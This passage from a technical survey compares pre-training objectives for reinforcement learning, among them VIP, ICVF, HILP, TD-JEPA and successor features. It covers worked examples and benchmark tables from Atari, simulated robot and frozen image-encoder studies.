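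The same feature fails for a reward of 1 per step in C. Under the same behaviour, an agent that starts in C collects 1 and never returns, so the values are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The best linear fit gives 0.19 for C and 0.24 for A, wrongly ranking A higher. Low-dimensional features can therefore represent the value of rewards that the agent keeps collecting for a long time, but they tend to represent brief, local rewards poorly.

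A nonlinear value network on top of the features only needs them to distinguish between states. The single feature barely distinguishes A from B, because its values for the two differ by about 0.2%.

### The objectives side by side

In the table below, "needs actions" refers only to training the representation or distance, since every method needs actions later to train a policy. "Directed" means that the distance or value can differ between a trip and the return trip.

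| Objective | Whose behaviour it models | Direction | Joins recordings | Needs actions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-count regression (VLD) | The data-collecting policy | Directed | No | No | A step count for two images |
| Time-contrastive learning (R3M) | The data-collecting policy | Symmetric | No | No | State features φ(s) |
| Contrastive critic | The data-collecting policy | Directed | Only through network generalisation | Yes, but a version for state values does not | Features of the current state and action, and of the goal |
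| VIP | Mostly the data-collecting policy, although the theory is about the best one | Symmetric | Hardly; other videos only push states apart | No | State features whose distances serve as a reward |
| ICVF | Agents pursuing many different goals | Directed | Yes | No | State features, plus features of outcomes and intentions |
| HILP | The best recorded routes at high τ, average behaviour at τ = 0.5 | Symmetric | Yes | No | State features, then a policy for each direction |
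| QRL | The shortest routes through recorded steps | Directed | Yes | No | A quasimetric distance and its encoder |
| MadDist | Between the recorded gaps and the shortest routes | Directed | Yes, through the triangle inequality | No | A quasimetric distance and its encoder |
| Dual goal representations | The best recorded routes | Directed | Yes | Yes in the main version | A description of the goal, φ(g) |

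## Comparisons on tasks defined by a reward

The four-state example assumed perfect training. In practice, a new pre-training method usually comes with its own data, network and learning algorithm, so its published scores rarely isolate the effect of the objective. A few studies hold most of these fixed. Some also include an agent without pre-training, which matters because an objective can outperform the others and still do worse than no pre-training.

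### A goal-conditioned loss on Atari

Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, tested a goal-conditioned loss on game scores. Their method, SGI, trains one encoder with three losses:

- S (self-prediction) predicts the features of later frames from the current frame and the actions in between.
- G (goal-conditioned learning) estimates Q(s,a,g) for made-up goals g.
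- I (inverse dynamics) predicts the action from two consecutive frames.

The encoder trained on three million recorded steps per game, which included actions but not rewards. The agent then practised each of 26 games for 100,000 steps, about two hours of play. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means human-level play. The encoder, data and fine-tuning were the same in every row of the table.

| Pre-training losses | Median score | Mean score |
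|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | 0.565 |
| S | 0.009 | −0.054 |
| G | 0.060 | 0.181 |
| S and G | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| I | 0.411 | 0.943 |
| G and I | 0.512 | 1.004 |
| S and I | 0.629 | 0.978 |
| S, G and I | 0.679 | 1.149 |

Pre-training with SGI's goal-conditioned loss alone gave much worse results than no pre-training. Schwarzer and colleagues found that without inverse dynamics, the encoder gave different screens similar features. SGI's goals are vectors in the encoder's feature space, so the encoder can probably make them easier to predict by making all its features similar. VIP and HILP penalise this kind of collapse, so this loss's low score is weak evidence about how well they work.

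The goal-conditioned loss helps once inverse dynamics prevents the collapse, raising the median from 0.411 to 0.512 without self-prediction and from 0.629 to 0.679 with it. Self-prediction added more to the median, but the goal-conditioned loss added more to the mean, so the table doesn't show which of the two is more useful. Pre-training the encoder to copy the recorded actions gave a median of 0.548, higher than the goal-conditioned loss and inverse dynamics together.

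The gain over no pre-training also depended on the fine-tuning method and the encoder's size. With ordinary learning rates, the full SGI encoder reached a median of only 0.429. Freezing it gave 0.499, and fine-tuning it with a learning rate 100 times lower gave the 0.679 in the table. With a standard three-layer encoder, SGI scored 0.423, while a roughly equivalent agent without pre-training scored 0.415.

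Later work on Atari dropped the goal-conditioned part. In *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined self-prediction with inverse dynamics and compared the result with other objectives, including R3M's time-contrastive loss. They pre-trained the same large network with each objective on ten million steps from 50 games. They then froze most of the network and trained the remaining layers on one game at a time, either by copying an expert or by 50,000 steps of online reinforcement learning.

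Objectives that use the order of frames did better than those that use single images, and slightly better than training the whole network from scratch. That baseline is weak for online learning, where a much smaller network trained from scratch often beat the large one. Objectives that also use actions helped further on the original games and on similar new ones, but added little on five games with unfamiliar rules. The benchmark includes neither VIP nor ICVF, so the main Atari evidence for goal-conditioned values is still ICVF's own test on four games.

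### Gains without images

*Representation Matters* (Yang and Nachum, 2021) compared objectives on four simulated walking and running robots, using exact states instead of images. Nearly every objective trained the same small encoder, which then stayed frozen. The learning algorithm was also fixed for each kind of later task. Each objective required 240 runs, with five seeds for each of 48 combinations of data and task.

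On average, pre-training multiplied scores by 1.5 in imitation learning, 2.5 in offline reinforcement learning, and 1.15 in online reinforcement learning. These averages may overstate the benefit, because Yang and Nachum left out methods that failed to converge. The offline gain is surprising because the encoder and the agent learned from the same recordings, so pre-training added no data. The offline algorithm used the same settings for every robot, so some of the gain may come from making a poorly tuned learner easier to train.

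Temporal contrastive learning, the objective closest to temporal distance, was among the best for offline and online reinforcement learning, as was an objective that predicts future rewards. Matching states over eight-step stretches generally worked better than using only neighbouring states. Predicting the next state, or its features, worked poorly.

A different objective, which fills in missing states in a short stretch of a recording, worked best for imitation. Adding a loss that reconstructs actions or rewards from the features made this objective worse for imitation but better for reinforcement learning. An encoder chosen by its imitation results may therefore be the wrong choice for a task with a reward.

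### Successor features

In the experiments so far, the agent had to learn each task after pre-training. Zero-shot methods avoid this by using successor features. For a policy π, these are the expected discounted sums of the features that the agent will see:

ψ^π(s,a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + … ]

where s₁ is the state after action a. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s)·w, then the weights can be moved outside the sum:

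Q(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)·w

As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, evaluating the policy on another such reward only requires changing w.

Suppose the two features are a robot's speed and height, and γ = 0.9. A running policy has speed 2 and height 1 at every step, so its successor features are (20, 10). A standing policy has speed 0 and height 1.5, so its successor features are (0, 15). If the reward is speed alone, running is worth 20 and standing 0. If the reward is speed plus five times height, the same successor features give 70 for running and 75 for standing, so standing becomes the better policy.

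A zero-shot agent needs more than two policies to choose from, so during pre-training it learns one for every weight vector z. Policy π_z picks the action with the highest ψ(s,a,z)·z, where ψ(s,a,z) are the policy's successor features. Given a new reward, the agent finds z by linearly regressing the reward on the underlying features, as HILP does. If the reward is exactly linear in those features and training was perfect, π_z is optimal.

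The features here must therefore describe rewards, whereas those of a frozen encoder serve as inputs to a policy. Features that work well as policy inputs may describe rewards badly. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) gives the example of coordinates x and y in a maze. A reward of the form ax + by can only favor going as far as possible in one direction, not stopping at a chosen spot.

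Two better features can solve this problem on a ring of n cells:

φ(s) = ( cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n) )

For a reward of 1 at cell g and 0 elsewhere, regression with equal weight on every cell gives a z that points along φ(g). The agent then maximises a multiple of

φ(s)·φ(g) = cos(2π(s−g)/n)

which is highest at g and falls off on both sides. Two features are thus enough to reach any of the n cells.

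### Ten sets of features and one algorithm

Touati and colleagues tested ten ways of learning φ, all with the same successor-feature algorithm. They also tested forward-backward representations (FB), which learn the features and their discounted sums together. The tasks were reaching 20 goals in a maze and 12 reward-specified tasks for three simulated robots: a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped. They repeated each task with up to three datasets and used ten seeds per setting. All the methods learned from the same recordings, except one that could use only its own dataset.

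Scores are percentages of what an ordinary offline agent achieved when trained on the same data with a reward attached to every step. FB reached 81%, and Laplacian features, the best of the separately learned features, reached 74%. The zero-shot agents learned each robot task's reward from only 10,000 labelled samples, so these percentages don't show how pre-training compares with learning from scratch on the same few labels.

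Laplacian features are closely related to temporal distance. Their loss is

E‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖² + a penalty that keeps the features uncorrelated

where s and s′ are consecutive states. It needs no actions and pulls neighbouring states together, while the penalty prevents collapse. A contrastive loss, which also brings states from nearby times together, gave inconsistent results. A related method that used temporal-difference learning to model the future states of the data-collecting policy did well on the walker and cheetah. Temporal closeness can therefore produce good features for rewards, but the way the loss uses it matters.

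Even random features worked well on the quadruped, so success there is weak evidence for any objective. All the environments were also deterministic, so the results don't show the difficulty that several distance methods have in stochastic environments.

### HILP and ICVF under one protocol

Bagatella and colleagues later compared HILP and ICVF with other ways of learning features. All methods used the same architecture and had comparable ranges of settings to choose from. Their own method, TD-JEPA, trains a network T to predict the discounted sum of its own future features. Its target is

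ψ(s′) + γT(φ(s′), a′, z)

where φ is the encoder that supplies the policy's input, ψ is a separate encoder that describes rewards, and a′ is the action that policy z would take next. BYOL-γ also predicts future features, but only those that follow under the data-collecting policy.

The table gives average returns (maximum 1,000) on tasks defined by a reward. The tasks use Touati and colleagues' three robots and a point mass.

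| Robot and input | Laplacian | ICVF | HILP | FB | BYOL-γ | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, states | 770 | 727 | 796 | 812 | 786 | 785 |
| Cheetah, states | 615 | 606 | 618 | 673 | 647 | 689 |
| Quadruped, states | 635 | 709 | 695 | 596 | 683 | 691 |
| Point mass, states | 345 | 436 | 371 | 513 | 465 | 479 |
| Average, states | 591 | 619 | 620 | 648 | 645 | 661 |
| Walker, images | 309 | 535 | 423 | 324 | 648 | 739 |
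| Cheetah, images | 242 | 395 | 333 | 622 | 680 | 706 |
| Quadruped, images | 430 | 583 | 514 | 475 | 570 | 627 |
| Point mass, images | 190 | 242 | 295 | 403 | 432 | 444 |
| Average, images | 293 | 439 | 391 | 456 | 582 | 629 |

With exact states, HILP and ICVF score about 40 points below TD-JEPA, although ICVF has the highest score on the quadruped. With images, HILP scores 238 points below TD-JEPA and ICVF scores 190 below. Methods that predict their own future features generally handled images better.

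For the ICVF column, Bagatella and colleagues trained successor features on top of ICVF's encoders. In ICVF's original form, as Stojanovic and Proutiere note, a separate offline algorithm trains on each reward. A low score in this column could therefore come from the adaptation.

The same study includes nine goal-reaching datasets. The table gives success rates in percent, first with exact states and then with images.

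| Goal-reaching dataset | ICVF | HILP | FB | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze, navigate | 80 / 86 | 84 / 85 | 73 / 97 | 70 / 97 |
| Ant, large maze, navigate | 58 / 43 | 53 / 47 | 37 / 77 | 57 / 75 |
| Ant, medium maze, stitch | 39 / 46 | 51 / 72 | 70 / 86 | 62 / 84 |
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 13 / 7 | 12 / 24 | 50 / 27 | 41 / 29 |
| Ant, medium maze, explore | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 52 / 2 | 20 / 0 |
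| One cube | 20 / 35 | 74 / 56 | 50 / 62 | 34 / 68 |
| Two cubes | 5 / 1 | 20 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 4 / 3 |
| Drawer-and-window scene | 45 / 8 | 44 / 5 | 13 / 4 | 38 / 14 |
| Button puzzle | 17 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 3 | 16 / 2 |
| Average | 31 / 25 | 38 / 33 | 39 / 40 | 38 / 41 |

When given exact states, HILP matched TD-JEPA on goal-reaching tasks but did worse on tasks defined by a reward, as one would expect of features trained on distances to goals. When given images, HILP did worse on both kinds of task, so difficulty describing rewards can't fully explain its weaker results with images.

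The image encoder is a likely cause. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept HILP's framework but trained the image encoder separately to focus on the parts of the image that matter for the dynamics. This raised average returns by more than 90% on the walker and quadruped. Two general-purpose encoder losses gave mixed results. On one cheetah task, one lowered the return from 297 to 80 and the other to 124. HILP's distances would therefore probably score higher on image tasks with a better encoder.

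None of these tables includes an agent without pre-training. Bagatella and colleagues made that comparison separately, on one image-based task per robot, and only for TD-JEPA and FB. Agents pre-trained with either method learned much faster than an agent starting from scratch, often even with a frozen encoder. It is unknown whether HILP's or ICVF's features would speed up learning as much.

### How much of the score comes from the objective

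*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) suggests that small changes to other parts of a method can matter as much as the choice of objective. It adds one line of code to TD-JEPA, which penalises the sum of the features' absolute values while the length of the feature vector stays fixed. This favours descriptions that use only a few features. Regression gives a weight to every feature, and when few states have a reward, irrelevant features can match the reward by chance.

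Average return on the four robots with exact states rose from 661 to 714, a gain larger than TD-JEPA's lead over HILP. Average success on the goal-reaching tasks rose from 38.0% to 48.4%. The new version scored highest in nine of 13 domains, in a comparison that again included HILP and ICVF. The same penalty might also improve the features of HILP and ICVF, so the wider gap is not evidence against temporal distance.

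The method of choosing z can also limit performance when the features are good. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) kept a pre-trained FB model unchanged and searched for a z with a higher estimated return than the usual method gives. Performance improved, so the model already contained better policies than the usual method had selected. A low zero-shot score therefore doesn't prove that the features lack the necessary information.

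It is also unclear whether features should model many policies or only the recorded behaviour. Bagatella and colleagues found that modelling many policies worked better on average, although modelling only the recorded behaviour could work well when the data came from near-experts. But Zheng and colleagues simplified FB to model only the data-collecting policy, and zero-shot performance improved by 24% on average over ten domains. In the original FB, the policies and the features depend on each other, which can prevent training from converging. A simpler target may work better because a network can learn it in practice.

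### Frozen image encoders

Most independent tests of R3M and VIP use them as frozen encoders. *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) tested them on seven groups of tasks, with one learning method per group. In the table, MVP is the larger of two versions of the masked autoencoder used in the V-PTR comparison. The last two columns show a network that starts with random weights, kept frozen in the first column and trained on the task in the second. All scores are out of 100.

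| Tasks and learning method | R3M | VIP | MVP | Random, frozen | Random, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand, imitation | 73.3 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 2.0 | 44.0 |
| Tabletop arm, imitation | 96.0 | 90.1 | 87.5 | 0.5 | 49.9 |
| Mostly locomotion, imitation | 81.1 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Three-fingered robot, imitation | 69.2 | 66.7 | 74.1 | 57.8 | 56.1 |
| Finding an object in a home, imitation | 22.7 | 26.4 | 55.0 | 19.2 | 28.5 |
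| Reaching the place in a photo, reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 48.8 | 68.1 | 42.1 | 62.5 |
| Moving to an object and picking it up, reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 7.2 | 65.4 | 10.8 | 47.6 |

R3M and VIP did much better than training from scratch on the first three groups and moderately better on the fourth, but worse on both reinforcement learning tasks. R3M scored below a frozen random network on one of those two tasks, and VIP did so on the other.

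R3M and VIP also fell below training from scratch on the object search, which used imitation, so their poor results were not limited to reinforcement learning. The three tasks where they failed all involve moving through a home, while both learned from video of people handling things. The type of task could therefore explain the pattern as well as the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning does.

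R3M and VIP use the same network architecture and were trained on similar human video, so comparing them best shows the effect of the objective, although R3M also learned from language. R3M scored higher on five of the seven task groups, and VIP scored higher on object search and on reaching the place shown in a photo. The photo task specifies its goal as an image, as VIP's training does, but VIP still did worse on it than training from scratch. MVP differs from both in architecture and data, so its higher navigation scores can't be attributed to its objective.

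Hu and colleagues compared learning methods on the same robot arm tasks, so that the effect of the method would not be confused with the effect of the task. For imitation, R3M was the best encoder, and one trained only on photographs came close. For reinforcement learning, the encoders ranked completely differently in two simulators, with CLIP doing very well in one and coming last in the other.

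Much of this disagreement is noise. In one simulator, CLIP led another encoder by about 20 percentage points, but the estimated probability that CLIP was really better was only 40–60%. Imitation results were less noisy. In the kitchen tasks, they also tended to be better when a linear probe recovered the true state from the features with less error (correlation −0.78).

On Atari, Kim and colleagues found that encoders that did well in imitation usually also did well in online reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.85 on the pre-training games, 0.61 on similar new games and 0.63 on games with unfamiliar rules. If these figures include the untrained baselines, as they appear to, the correlation among good encoders could be weaker. Imitation can therefore identify a poor encoder with little compute, but it is less reliable for choosing between two good ones for a task with a reward.
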